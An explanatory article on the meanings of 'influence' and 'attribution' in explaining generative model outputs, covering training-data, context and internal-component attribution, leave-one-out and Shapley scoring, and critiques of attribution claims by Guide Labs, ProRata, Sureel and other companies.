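# What "Influence" and "Attribution" Mean in Explanations of Generative Model Outputs

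## What the two words refer to

A generative model is a computer program trained on a large collection of examples to produce text, images or other material. People who explain its outputs often trace them to a source, saying that an article "influenced" an answer or "attributing" the answer to the article. Each word has several technical meanings, which developed in research fields that had little contact with one another.

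Suppose that someone asks a chatbot with web search for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and the chatbot answers "Austin". Four people might each name a source for that answer, and all four might be right:

- A page about Texas was in the training data, and a model trained without it would have been less likely to answer "Austin".
- The chatbot fetched a travel guide from the web just before it answered, and without the guide "Austin" would have been less probable.
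- An encyclopedia entry states that Austin is the capital of Texas, although the model never processed that entry, in training or since.
- A pattern of activity inside the model stands for "Texas", and suppressing it changes the answer.

The encyclopedia entry had no part in producing the answer, yet it is the one a fact-checker would want.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from the AI company Anthropic, completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Between "Dallas" and "Austin" they found a group of features for Texas. Features are their name for internal patterns that often represent a recognisable concept. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated the corresponding ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". They also found a shortcut alongside this two-step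 route, so even this one word has more than one internal cause.

### How a language model is trained and produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words, fragments of words and special characters. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. The higher the logit, the more likely that token is to come next, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. The system then picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the computation.

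The probability of a complete answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, as *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) sets out. If an answer has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the whole answer has a probability of 0.36. Removing a document might lower that to 0.30 without changing the printed answer, so an attribution method can detect an effect that a reader would not see.

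A model computes logits from tokens through a long chain of arithmetic, and its parameters are the adjustable numbers in that chain. GPT-3, a predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT, has 175 billion parameters, according to *Words as Difference Makers* (2026), a paper on how language models handle causal structure in text. Training sets the parameters' values. The developer runs the model over existing text and computes a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.7, and 0.01 gives about 4.6.

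The training program uses the gradient to determine which way to move each parameter to lower the loss. The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes when a parameter changes by a tiny amount. The program shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats the step with more text a very large number of times. Researchers can run the same kind of calculation on a finished model to find how sharply an answer's probability responds to a small change in some part of the input.

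Once training ends, the model has no access to the training texts. It may still reproduce a passage word for word if its parameters encode it, but a training page can affect an answer only through the parameters, where its effect is mixed with the effects of the rest of the training data.

Inside the model, each token becomes an embedding, a list of numbers that successive layers revise. Software can also make such a list for a whole passage and compare two passages by how close their lists are. Attention layers move information between positions in the text. Each contains several units called attention heads. When processing a position, a head gives a weight to that position and every earlier one, then combines information from them in those proportions. The weights add up to one, which makes them look like shares of a whole.

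### Where a source can sit

When a model answers, it also uses its context, which consists of the user's question, the earlier conversation, and any documents that a search tool has retrieved and added. A source can therefore be in the training data, the context or the model itself. Training data attribution scores training examples by their contribution to the model's behaviour. Context attribution scores passages in the prompt or in retrieved documents by their contribution to an output, and component attribution does the same for internal parts such as attention heads or features.

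Separate research communities developed these methods, each with its own vocabulary. In *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) argue that the methods differ mainly in the kind of source they examine. All of them alter something and observe the result, or compute gradients, or fit a simple linear model to a complicated one. Readers therefore can't tell from a technique's name what kind of source it scored. A "gradient-based attribution" might score a training example, a sentence in the prompt or a part of the network.

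The size of the source also varies. In *ContextCite*, a source can be a document, a paragraph, a sentence or a single word, though Cohen-Wang and colleagues mostly use sentences. For training data, *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) lists work on sources ranging from single tokens to whole domains of text. Scores for sources of one size can't safely be converted into scores for sources of another. For example, if a newspaper had a thousand articles in the training data that repeated the same facts, removing any one of them would change almost nothing, even though removing all of them would change a great deal.

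### Causing an answer and supporting it

None of these locations fits the encyclopedia entry, which supports the answer but did not produce it. In *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) distinguished corroborative attribution, which identifies sources that support what an output says, from contributive attribution, which identifies sources that helped cause the model to produce it. They called "attribution" an "overloaded, ambiguous term" because people working on citations used it for finding text that supports a statement, while people studying training data used it for finding the examples that shaped the model.

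The paper's running example is a model that answers the question "What is the diameter of the moon?" with "3,475 kilometers". A corroborating source might contain that figure word for word, paraphrase the claim, or contain statements that imply it. The same sources would support the answer whichever model gave it.

A contributive claim needs a counterfactual, a statement of what the model would have done if something had been different. Here the counterfactual involves a second model, trained on the same data without the source. Worledge and colleagues describe two ways to compare it with the original: comparing losses, which shows whether the original answer has become less probable, and comparing the models' outputs. Suppose the model trained without a certain page outputs "At least 3,000 kilometers". The precise figure is missing, so the page contributed. If it outputs "3,475,000 meters",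 the claim is the same in different units, so the page does not count as contributing, even though the probability of the original wording may have dropped sharply. Worledge and colleagues note that existing methods for training data compare losses. A high score from such a method may mean only that the wording depended on the page.

Worledge and colleagues use "contributive attribution" only for training data, whereas Cohen-Wang and colleagues apply the term to the context. The wider usage seems better, because a document in the prompt can cause an answer as much as a training page can. Cohen-Wang and colleagues consider a model that misinterprets a fact in a document and produces a false statement. Someone looking for support for the statement would find none in the document, but someone looking for its cause would find the misinterpreted passage, which they need to correct the error.

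Conversely, a page can support an answer but have almost no effect on it. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, give the example of a question about a command in pandas, a software library. The prompt includes a page of documentation that correctly states which version of the library the command works in. If the model's parameters already contain that fact, deleting the page hardly changes the answer, so a method that works by deletion may score the page near zero. Trinh and colleagues tested four context attribution methods and found that the scores depended on whether the information was only in the context or also in the parameters.

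Trinh and colleagues count this as a failure of the methods, but whether it is one depends on what the methods were wanted for. They distinguish whether the text of a passage contributed from whether the knowledge in it did. A near-zero score may be accurate about the text, but a reader who takes it to mean that the page was irrelevant throws away evidence that would have confirmed the answer.

### Where the words come from

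"Influence" comes from robust statistics, the study of how well statistical methods hold up when some of the data are odd. *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation* (Hampel, 1974) treats what is essentially the first derivative of an estimator, which is how fast a statistic changes as the data change slightly. The effect of one outlier is a rough example. If nine people earn 30,000 a year and a tenth earns 3 million, the tenth person raises the mean from 30,000 to 327,000 but has no influence on the median, which stays at 30,000.

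Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought the idea into modern machine learning. They asked how a prediction would change if one training example were missing or slightly different. Retraining the model for every example would have been far too slow, so they calculated the effect of giving an example slightly more weight and extrapolated from that to removing it. "Influence" can therefore mean the effect of removing an example or the effect of slightly changing its weight, and people who use the word do not always say which they mean.

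"Attribution" has more varied origins. In research on feature importance, which scores the pixels or words of an input, *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) informally described it as assigning "the blame (or credit)" for an output. The paper's method corresponds to a rule economists had used to split a project's cost among its participants. Its scores are shares that add up to the difference between the output for the real input and the output for a neutral baseline, such as a black image.

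Reasonable rules can divide credit differently, though. Suppose one left shoe and three right shoes make one pair. The rule that Sundararajan and colleagues favour gives all the credit for the pair to the left shoe, because it is the item in short supply. Another established rule, from the economists Shapley and Shubik, gives half the credit to the left shoe and half to the right shoes together. Sundararajan and colleagues work through the same case in symbols and concede that the choice between the two results is "somewhat subjective".

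In research on generated text, attribution is closer to citing. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, call a statement "attributable to identified sources" if an ordinary listener would accept the sentence "According to P, s", where P is the source and s is the statement. One of their examples is the statement that George Harrison was 25 when the album *Wonderwall Music* came out. It passes the test if the source is a paragraph that gives Harrison's date of birth as 25 February 1943 and the album's release as November 1968, though the listener has to do the subtraction. They leave the paragraph's accuracy to other checks. Passing the test is also not evidence that the model relied on the paragraph.

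Outside research, attribution usually means credit. The six copyright licences of the non-profit Creative Commons require anyone who reuses a work to give "appropriate credit", link to the licence and indicate any changes, as its *Attribution & AI Outputs* (2026) explains. This kind of credit needs a name, but training examples are unlikely to include information about who wrote them, according to Creative Commons' July 2026 post *Attribution in the Age of AI*. A technical method could therefore correctly identify the page that most shaped an answer without identifying anyone to credit.

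### Tracing an answer and disclosing the training data

A developer can also acknowledge sources for a whole model by publishing a list or summary of its training data, and some laws now require this. The July post treats this as a form of attribution, but one that identifies what made the model capable of producing outputs at all, rather than what it used for a particular output. Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* and regard dataset-level attribution as a prerequisite for tracing single outputs. That seems right, since nobody can trace an answer to a training page without knowing which pages the model was trained on.

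Disclosing training sources, however, does not show where a particular answer came from, because even a complete list applies equally to every answer the model gives. A company that replies "we publish our training sources" to someone who asked where an answer came from has not answered the question. Links beneath a chatbot's answer do relate to that specific answer. But they offer corroboration, as Creative Commons points out, and do not establish that the linked page caused the output.

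### The quantity and the method

Two terms from statistics help distinguish such claims. The estimand is the quantity one wants to know, and the estimator is the method one uses to approximate it. Suppose a household wants to know how much its refrigerator adds to the yearly electricity bill. The estimand is the difference between this year's bill and what the bill would have been without the refrigerator. The household can't observe both, so it unplugs the refrigerator for a week in March and multiplies the saving by 52. This estimator will be somewhat off because a refrigerator uses more electricity in summer. Several trials spread over the year would give a better estimate.

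Suppose a neighbour turns the refrigerator's thermostat by one degree and measures how much the bill changes, while an electrician measures the refrigerator's share of the house's current at noon. Even if both measure perfectly, their numbers will differ from the household's, because each is measuring a different estimand. Unplugging the refrigerator is like removing a source, turning the thermostat is like computing a gradient, and measuring the share of current is like reading an attention weight.

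Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) apply this reasoning to training data attribution in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* Different methods often rank the same training examples differently, and researchers have commonly blamed approximation error. Li and colleagues argue that a more basic cause is that the methods have different estimands. They tested this on a classifier for small pictures of clothing, keeping the change to the training examples and the way of updating the model fixed, and varying only the behaviour they measured. Ranking the examples by their effect on the loss gave a markedly different order from ranking them by their effect on the logit. The classifier is far simpler than a chatbot, but this let them compute the effects exactly, so approximation error can't explain the disagreement between the two rankings.

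## Finding out which measure a product claim rests on

Product announcements seldom specify an estimand. A company's technical paper, patent or help page may give enough detail to identify one, and five questions help a reader look for it.

1. Which output does the claim cover? It might be a single word, a whole answer, or everything the model will ever produce.
2. Which pool of sources did the software choose from? Software that searches only the documents retrieved for an answer will never name a training page, however much that page mattered.
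3. What does the software compute? The answer should contain a verb for something a person could carry out, such as removing, retraining, matching or counting. "Traces" and "shapes" don't describe an operation.
4. What is the number a share of? If a company gives an article a 30% share in an answer, it may have found that three of the answer's ten statements match the article. It may also mean that the article's owner supplied 30% of the training files. Some scores are not shares of anything.
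5. What result would prove the claim false? If a song influenced a generated track, a model trained without the song should produce something different, or at least give the track a different probability. A claim that no result could contradict tells a reader nothing about the model.

In *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) make a claim narrow enough for a reader to answer all five questions about it. Most of the team works for Neutune, a South Korean company whose program MixAudio generates stems, the separate instrument parts of a song. For each stem, the user supplies a short recording as a prompt and may add a mix of existing stems as context. The program records these inputs, so nobody has to infer the pool from the output. The team claims that a stem takes its timbre from the prompt and its harmony from the context.

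To test this, Kim and colleagues swapped one input at a time and generated the stem again. When they changed the context, the stem's harmonic correlation with the new context rose from 0.00 to 0.21, its correlation with the old one fell from 0.21 to 0.02, and the timbre hardly changed. These correlations are meaningful only in comparison with the scores for unrelated clips (0.02) and for a stem and its own input (0.20), and they are not shares of influence. On a rival system, ACE-Step, the correlation with the context stayed between 0.00 and 0.10 throughout, so the claim about harmony fails for that system. The record of inputs can't show whether MixAudio has reproduced a track from its training data, and Kim and colleagues searched for such copies separately.

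### Steerling-8B and its training data

In February 2026 Guide Labs released Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. The company's announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), calls it the first interpretable model that can "trace any token it generates" to the input, to concepts a person can understand, and to the training data. The announcement also refers to training data that "drove the output". A month later, in *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026), Guide Labs promised to trace harmful outputs to the specific training documents that "shaped" them.

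Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, a later technical paper, describes the operation behind these verbs. The company cut the training text into about 11 billion chunks and used a separate embedding model to turn each chunk into a list of 1,024 numbers. When Steerling produces an answer, software splits that into chunks too. For each chunk, it averages Steerling's internal numbers into a list of 4,096, and a small neural network converts that list to the embedding model's format. A search then returns the training chunks with the most similar lists.

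This procedure doesn't remove a chunk from the training data or estimate what would happen without it. Guide Labs writes in the paper, "We do not claim training influence", and describes the search as a "scalable proxy for influence rather than a faithful or causal account". Yet in the same paper it introduces the method by asking which training examples are "most influential" to an output, which could mislead even a careful reader.

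The scores look like percentages, which adds to the risk of misreading them. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks whether to put all their savings into one stock, and the search returns three training passages about investment risk, each with a score of 0.96. These scores measure closeness. They can't be shares of the answer, because three shares of 96% would add up to 288%. Since the scores are identical, they also don't distinguish between the three passages.

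Closeness may establish little, as an example in Guide Labs' March post shows. Steerling began a proof by contradiction that the square root of 2 is irrational. The search returned several passages, including an extract about disproof by counterexample, a different technique. The extract is on a related topic, but it does not support the statement about the square root of 2, and its being listed is not evidence that Steerling learned the proof from it.

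The search may also depend on the separate embedding model's measure of similarity rather than Steerling's. Guide Labs defines this kind of attribution as a ranking under the model's own encoder, and argues that the scores therefore reflect how the model represents text. But in the working system, Guide Labs trained the translating network to reproduce the list that the separate embedding model would give for the same chunk. If the network did this perfectly, the search would return the same results as pasting Steerling's answer straight into the embedding model. Steerling's internal numbers would then make no difference to the ranking, and the search would work just as well on text that a person had written.

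Guide Labs tested the index, which compresses each stored list from 4,096 bytes to 64. This compression might cause the search to miss close matches. For 1,000 chunks taken from the index, the search found the chunk itself among its top ten results 96.8% of the time. This is good evidence that the compression does little harm, but the test did not measure whether a retrieved passage affected an answer.

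Guide Labs says it uses similarity because classical influence functions are intractable for a model with 8 billion parameters. They require a calculation on a table with an entry for every pair of parameters, which at that size is about 64 quintillion entries. A similarity search is quick, and users can open the source pages it returns. If a model recites a stranger's phone number, a training page with the same number is a useful lead even if no one has measured the page's influence.

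Press coverage presented resemblance as origin. According to Dataconomy's *New Steerling-8B model can trace every single word back to its training*, users can trace generated text "directly back to its training origins". Guide Labs is partly responsible, because it had described a demonstration as showing where the model's knowledge "originates". That demonstration broke down the concepts in a passage by training collection, such as Wikipedia, which is different again from measuring the similarity of individual chunks.

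The company's marketing still uses the stronger wording. *Interpretable Intelligence* (Adebayo, 2024), a post that Guide Labs' chief executive revised in March 2026, credits Steerling with "full training data traceability". In June, *Introducing Clarity* (Plant and Guo, 2026) announced the launch of a platform built on the model. It says that current AI systems cannot trace output back to input or training data, and promises that Clarity fixes this.

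Complete Music Update (2026), a music industry newsletter, compared a headline in the Japanese newspaper Nikkei about Sony's attribution technology with the underlying research paper and found a similar gap, which it called "fairly big".

### The model's other two attributions

"Trace" covers two further quantities in Steerling, and both have a better claim to the word.

To trace an answer to the prompt, Guide Labs measures how much the logit of an output token would change if a given prompt token were absent. Absence is hard to define for most language models. A developer can replace the token with zeros or a random token, but the model may never have been trained on such an input, so the logit may change more because the replacement is unusual than because the original token is gone. Steerling was trained to predict tokens hidden behind a special mask token, so it has a learned representation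 of missing information that can stand in for the absent token. If the logit for "risk" is 9 with "stock" in the prompt and 7 with the mask token in its place, "stock" scores 2.

The software estimates the score with integrated gradients rather than computing it directly from that definition. This method, from Sundararajan and colleagues, takes the difference in a model's output between a real input and a neutral baseline and divides it among the parts of the input. The software moves the numbers for a token in small steps from the blank to the real word and adds up the logit's sensitivity along the way, much as a driver could work out distance from a series of speedometer readings. If every other token stays fixed and the steps are small enough, the result equals the change in the logit from blanking that word.

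In the usual form of integrated gradients, however, all the tokens move together from blank to their actual values. The scores then divide up a different total, the difference between the model's output for the full prompt and for an entirely blank one. Guide Labs writes its formula for a single token and does not specify what happens to the others. The choice matters when words have overlapping effects. If "savings" or "stock" alone would be enough to make the answer about investing, blanking only one changes little, but moving both together produces a larger change that is divided between their scores.

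The claim that the calculation follows "a path of states the model was trained on" also seems too strong. Steerling was trained on whole words and whole blanks, which are the two ends of the path. The points in between are blends of a word and a blank, which the masking procedure does not produce.

Concept attribution is simpler to check, because Guide Labs built it into the model. Just before the final step, Steerling's internal state becomes a sum of parts. According to Guide Labs, these are about 33,000 concepts with human-readable names, about 100,000 "discovered" concepts that the model learned on its own, and a residual for the rest. The final step is linear, so each part adds a specific amount to the logit. For example, if the logit for "risk" is 10, named concepts might contribute 6, discovered concepts 3 and the residual 1. Deleting a concept that contributes 2, with the other parts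 unchanged, would lower the logit to 8.

These are shares of a known total, and anyone with the model's weights can verify them. But they describe only the last step, not why a concept became active, which depends on the prompt, the parameters and all the earlier layers. Guide Labs therefore promises only "a targeted guarantee for specified attribution queries" and does not claim to explain every neuron or attention head.

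A concept's name may also be incomplete. Guide Labs gives the example of a concept labelled "sports" that also carries hidden information about gender. The arithmetic would be correct, but someone reading the label would misunderstand what had produced the answer. In its February announcement, Guide Labs reported that on text held back from training, over 84% of the contribution to each token came through concepts. That figure includes the discovered concepts, so the part a reader could follow through named concepts may be much smaller.

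### ProRata's contribution scores

ProRata sells attribution to publishers and AI platforms, and promises to measure "the value each source contributes" to an answer. The company now describes four steps on its website. Its software breaks the answer into claims, which ProRata defines as "atomic units of fact". It looks for matching claims in the sources used to generate the answer, then calculates what proportion of all the claims each source provided. Finally, it displays the proportions as a coloured bar, which the company compares to a nutrition label.

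ProRata calculates the number by matching an answer's claims to documents and counting them, so it is a share of the claims. In the terms of Worledge and colleagues, this is corroborative attribution, even though ProRata calls the result a contribution. The bar would look the same if the model had ignored the documents and still given the same answer. A document that influenced how the model organised its answer, but supplied none of the facts, would get no share.

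ProRata's description does not make clear which sources its software searches. In describing the method, ProRata says the software searches "the sources used to generate the answer", but in its FAQ it also refers to an "agreed source corpus". If that corpus contains documents that the model never received, a match with one of them can only be corroboration.

Creative Commons complained in July 2026 that ProRata's methods were unpublished, which made it hard to tell what the company was doing or how accurate it was. The four steps partly explain what the company does, but they omit the rules that determine the score. Suppose an answer makes ten claims. Four appear only in a newspaper article, three only in an encyclopedia, two in both, and one in neither. The newspaper's share is 60% if it gets full credit for the shared claims, 50% if the two sources split them, and 40% if the encyclopedia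 gets them. ProRata does not explain on that page which rule it uses, how closely a passage must match a claim, or whether a trivial claim counts as much as an important one. It also gives no error rate there, so the page does not resolve the complaint about accuracy.

ProRata calculates a score because, it says, a citation only points to a source, whereas publishers and AI platforms negotiating payments want to know how much each source provided. It also says that the score does not determine payment, which depends on rights and contracts, and that a claim is not necessarily false because the software finds no support for it in one collection of documents. A publisher could reasonably use the score as evidence that an answer overlaps with its articles. "Your articles support 40% of the statements in this answer" would describe that evidence better than "your articles contributed 40%".

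### Influence in music licensing

According to Water & Music's *How music AI attribution actually works*, music attribution technology "aims to establish causal relationships", whereas tools that detect copyright infringement or deepfakes only flag similarity. The article names Musical AI, Sureel and Soundverse as start-ups that promise to track influence at the level of the model.

Other companies, including LANDR, offer a simpler scheme that divides the money by each contributor's share of the dataset. Someone who supplied 2% of the training tracks might receive 2% of the money for every output. An auditor could check that figure by counting files, but it can't show what influenced a particular track, and neither can a published list of training data.

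Water & Music's description of Musical AI identifies the training data as the pool of sources, but not the operation used to measure influence. "Model-level tracking of influence" could describe estimating the effect of removing a song or logging how much the model's parameters moved while training on it. A rights holder who wants to know what a Musical AI percentage means would have to ask the company which of these, if either, it computes.

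Sureel has published more, though its documents suggest two different measures. Warner Music Group (2026), which announced on 10 June that it had agreed to buy the company, describes Sureel's technology as creating "AI DNA" for every work and tracing how AI models use the work's elements. In July, Sureel AI and Symphonic Distribution promised that rights owners could track the "use" of their works in AI-generated content. The start-up programme Creative Destruction Lab, in *Sureel*, describes a "percentage-wise attribution", in real time, to every copyright holder whose work went into training.

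Two patent documents describe different ways to arrive at such a percentage. *Model-based attribution for content generated by an artificial intelligence (AI)* (Aykut and Kuhn, 2024), a patent that belongs to Sureel, describes a system that trains the model on one creator's works, determines their combined influence on the model during that training, and records the result in a "static attribution vector", a list of figures for the different creators. The patent's abstract does not define influence. The system draws up the list before any user requests a song, so the list alone would give the same percentages for every output. The system bases the final attribution "at least in part" on this list, so it could also use information about the output.

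The other document, *Output-based attribution for content, including musical content, generated by an artificial intelligence*, starts from the finished music. Software divides a generated track into segments, such as verses and choruses or separate instruments, and turns each segment into an embedding. It measures the distance from each embedding to those of segments in the training data, then pays the people who made the training tracks according to those distances. The stated purpose is to find the proportion of content "used by" the AI, but the software measures resemblance, and two songs can resemble each other because both borrow from a third.

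Companies sometimes patent methods that they never sell, so these documents do not show what Sureel's customers get. *Generating Music, Paying Musicians*, an article about a licence from the Swedish royalty collector STIM, links the commercial product to the static vectors and reports that developers must build Sureel's proprietary technology into their training process. This requirement would rule out existing generators such as Suno and Udio, which were trained without it.

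In one undated version of its website, however, Sureel offers to encode a customer's training images and then calculate percentages from only a text prompt and the finished image. In another, Sureel combines its observations during training with an analysis of each new prompt, and recommends this "integrated option" as the most precise. Precision would normally mean closeness to a true value, but the excerpts don't identify that value. If a songwriter's statement shows 12% influence, the songwriter needs to know which method produced the figure, because a method based on observations during training and one that compares finished tracks could reasonably give different percentages.

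Kim and colleagues argue that estimates of training influence are not yet reliable enough to base royalties on. The only way to verify such an estimate is to retrain the model without the work, which is rarely feasible at scale. They also cite research in which the same training tracks ranked near the top for different outputs, which suggests that a score may reflect the scoring method more than the song. Neutune has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells an alternative that relies on recorded inputs, but the estimates are still hard to check.

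A music publisher might argue that payment should reflect more than the effect of removal. *What does an attribution engine actually do?* distinguishes mathematical similarity, causality, and what listeners recognise. Two tracks can share a chord progression and tempo and sound nothing alike. A distinctive vocal style can also remind listeners of an artist who never recorded anything like the song. Corton, who wrote the paper, wants all three measures but concedes that nobody has agreed how to weight them. Even with better measurement, people would still have to choose the weights, because that choice is a judgment about who deserves money.

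Corton therefore wants organisations with no ties to any AI platform or rights holder to handle attribution. Sureel would not meet that condition under Warner's ownership. Warner says it wants artists and songwriters to benefit whenever AI-generated works or training use their music, and it may pursue that aim honestly. But it would own both a large catalogue and the system that calculates the catalogue's share, so other rights holders have good reason to ask for the method and its test results.

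### Claims and the quantities behind them

| Claim | Quantity computed | What the published description leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B traces a token to the prompt (Guide Labs) | Change in the logit against a trained blank, estimated by integrated gradients | Whether the other prompt tokens stay fixed during the calculation |
| Steerling-8B traces a token to concepts (Guide Labs) | Each concept's additive part of the final logit | Why a concept became active, and whether its label covers everything it encodes |
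| Steerling-8B traces a token to its training data (Guide Labs) | Similarity between chunks of text, in a separate model's embedding format | What would change without the retrieved text; the company disclaims any estimate of this |
| A source "contributed" a percentage of an answer (ProRata) | Proportion of the answer's claims that match the source | How the software splits and matches claims, who gets credit for shared ones, and how often it errs |
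| A creator has a percentage of influence on an output (*Generating Music, Paying Musicians*, on Sureel) | Influence recorded during training in one patent document, and distance between embeddings in another | The definition of influence, how the product combines the methods, and any test of accuracy |
| Musical AI tracks influence at the level of the model (Water & Music) | Not identified | The operation, what the score is a share of, and what would prove it wrong |

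## Removing a source and measuring the change

The most direct evidence that a source helped cause an output comes from removing the source and running the system again, which researchers call ablation. In the simplest form, leave-one-out, they remove only one source and use the change in the output as that source's score.

### Retraining, rerunning and patching

To remove a training example, a researcher has to train a second model without it. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek, 2026) defines the ideal score for a set of training examples as the increase in loss on a test case when the model is retrained by the same procedure without that set. If the loss rises from 0.7 to 1.2, the set scores 0.5. Retraining takes a lot of compute, so most methods only estimate this score, often with gradients. Two training runs can also produce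 different models by chance, even on identical data.

Removing a passage from a prompt takes much less computation, because the model doesn't have to be retrained. Cohen-Wang and colleagues delete the passage and compute how probable the original answer is under the shortened prompt, rather than having the model write a new answer. When they score a single statement from a longer answer, they keep everything the model wrote before it, so a passage that affected the statement only by shaping an earlier sentence would get little credit.

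The third experiment, activation patching, takes place inside the model. An activation is the set of numbers that an internal part, such as an attention head, outputs while the model processes a prompt. The researcher overwrites one activation with its value from a different prompt, runs the remaining layers, and compares the outputs. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) describes software that repeats this for one connection after another, working backwards from the output. For the question about Dallas, a researcher might run a second question about Oakland, save the activation of one attention head, and paste it into the Dallas run. If "Sacramento" becomes more likely, the head carried information that distinguishes the two questions.

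Retraining changes only the parameters, deleting a passage changes only the prompt, and patching changes only an intermediate result. Deleting a passage from the prompt therefore doesn't measure the influence of the training data, because the same trained model produces the answers before and after the deletion. If the answer stays the same, it may come from something the model learned, as in the pandas example, but the experiment can't identify the training page, and another passage in the prompt might explain the result just as well.

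### Two documents that state the same fact

Leave-one-out can give a misleading impression even when every measurement is exact. Suppose a prompt contains three documents. A and B both state the fact that the user asks for, and C is irrelevant and never affects the answer. The probability of the correct answer depends on which of the informative documents the model receives:

| Informative documents in the prompt | Probability of the answer |
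|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 |
| A only | 0.88 |
| B only | 0.89 |
| A and B | 0.90 |

Removing A lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.89, so A's leave-one-out score is 0.01. B scores 0.02 and C scores zero. Removing A and B together lowers the probability by 0.80, so reading the individual scores as shares of responsibility would greatly understate how much the documents mattered.

The Shapley value, from game theory, divides that 0.80 among the documents. Each document's share is the average rise in probability when it is added to the prompt, taken over every order in which the documents could be added one at a time. If A is added before B, it raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.88, a rise of 0.78. If A is added after B, the rise is only 0.01. Both orders are equally common, so A's share is 0.395. B raises the probability by 0.79 if added before A and by 0.02 if added after, so its share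 is 0.405. C's share is zero because adding it doesn't raise the probability in any order.

For document i among n documents, the formula is:

φ(i) = sum over every set S without i of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here v(S) is the probability of the answer when the prompt contains only the documents in S, and |S| is the number of documents in S. The first bracket is the fraction of all possible orders in which exactly the documents in S come before document i. The second is the change in the probability when document i is added to S. With three documents, the fraction is 1/3 when S is empty, 1/6 when S contains one document, and 1/3 when S contains both of the others. A's score is therefore the sum of 0.78 × 1/3 (A comes first), 0.78 × 1/6 (A comes after C alone), 0.01 × 1/6 (A comes after B alone) and 0.01 × 1/3 (A comes last), which is again 0.395.

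Deng and colleagues list four conditions that only the Shapley value satisfies together:

- A source that never changes anything scores zero.
- Two sources that add the same amount to every set score the same.
- If one outcome is the sum of two others, so are its scores.
- The scores add up to the whole effect.

Leave-one-out fails the last condition here, because its scores add up to 0.03.

Both results are correct. Deng and colleagues explain that both methods take a weighted average of what a source adds to different sets of other sources, but they use different weights. Leave-one-out puts all the weight on the case where every other source is present, so it suits a company that wants to know how much the probability would fall if A's publisher withdrew permission. The answer is 0.01, and the Shapley value would mislead the company by suggesting a fall of 0.395. But leave-one-out is unsuitable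 for dividing a fee between the two publishers, because it leaves 0.77 of the 0.80 unassigned.

The Shapley weights are also a choice. The Banzhaf value, another rule from game theory, gives every combination of the other sources equal weight, which makes rankings more stable when the measurements are noisy. With A and B, it gives the same scores as Shapley. When any one of three interchangeable documents is enough to raise the probability from 0.10 to 0.90, each document gets 0.27 under Shapley and 0.20 under Banzhaf. The Banzhaf scores then add up to 0.60 rather than the full increase of 0.80.

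These details matter when money depends on them. Creative Commons mentions a service, Index by Parallel, that uses Shapley values to show writers what their content is worth to AI agents. *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025) recommends them for paying the owners of documents behind an AI summary, partly because a document that repeats what others say earns less, which should encourage original work. But an owner can sometimes earn more in total by duplicating a document, even though each copy earns less. Suppose two rival publishers have equally good articles and each gets 0.40. If one of them posts its article at a second address and the search retrieves both copies, each of the three documents gets about 0.27, which raises that publisher's total to 0.53. Treating all of a publisher's pages as a single source would remove the incentive to post duplicates.

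Real documents often state the same fact in more than one place. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) examined benchmark questions about long reports with charts and tables. The benchmark's answer key gives the location of each fact, but for 19.5% of the questions in their main sample, a needed fact also appeared somewhere the key didn't list. One report gives the share of voters who saw more mudslinging than in past elections (92%) in a chart and a sentence on page 7, and again in a chart and a sentence on page 34.

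Yuan and colleagues then gave four models six pages at a time, always including a copy of the fact, and masked the location listed in the answer key. Qwen2.5-VL-7B had answered 29 of these questions correctly, and 86% of those answers stayed correct after the masking. When the researchers masked every copy they knew of, 31% stayed correct. Across the four models, 41–56% of correct answers stayed correct under the first mask but failed under the second. These percentages come from only 25 to 32 questions per model, chosen because copies existed, so they show how often the first mask misleads when a copy is present, but not how often the problem arises in everyday use.

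Yuan and colleagues conclude that masking one location tests whether the model needed that location, while masking every location where the fact appears tests whether it needed the fact. Neither test shows which copy the model used. Shapley scores don't show this for documents A and B either, because the two scores are nearly equal whether the model used one document or both.

### Estimating effects from random subsets

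An exact Shapley calculation for a prompt of 98 sentences would need a run for every combination, about 3 followed by 29 zeros. Leave-one-out would need 98 runs in addition to the original. In an example from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, a question about the weather in Antarctica, ContextCite managed with 32. It works as follows:

1. Software creates random versions of the prompt, keeping or deleting each sentence with even odds.
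2. For each version, it computes the probability p of the original answer and converts this to log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). Probabilities stop at 0 and 1, whereas log-odds can take any value, which suits the next step better.
3. It fits a linear model that predicts the log-odds by adding up a weight for each sentence present. A penalty pushes most of the weights to zero.
4. Each sentence's weight becomes its score.

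The software can estimate 98 weights from only 32 measurements because it assumes most of the weights are zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that a statement usually depends on a few sentences, even in a long prompt. If an answer drew on dozens of sentences, 32 measurements would probably be too few.

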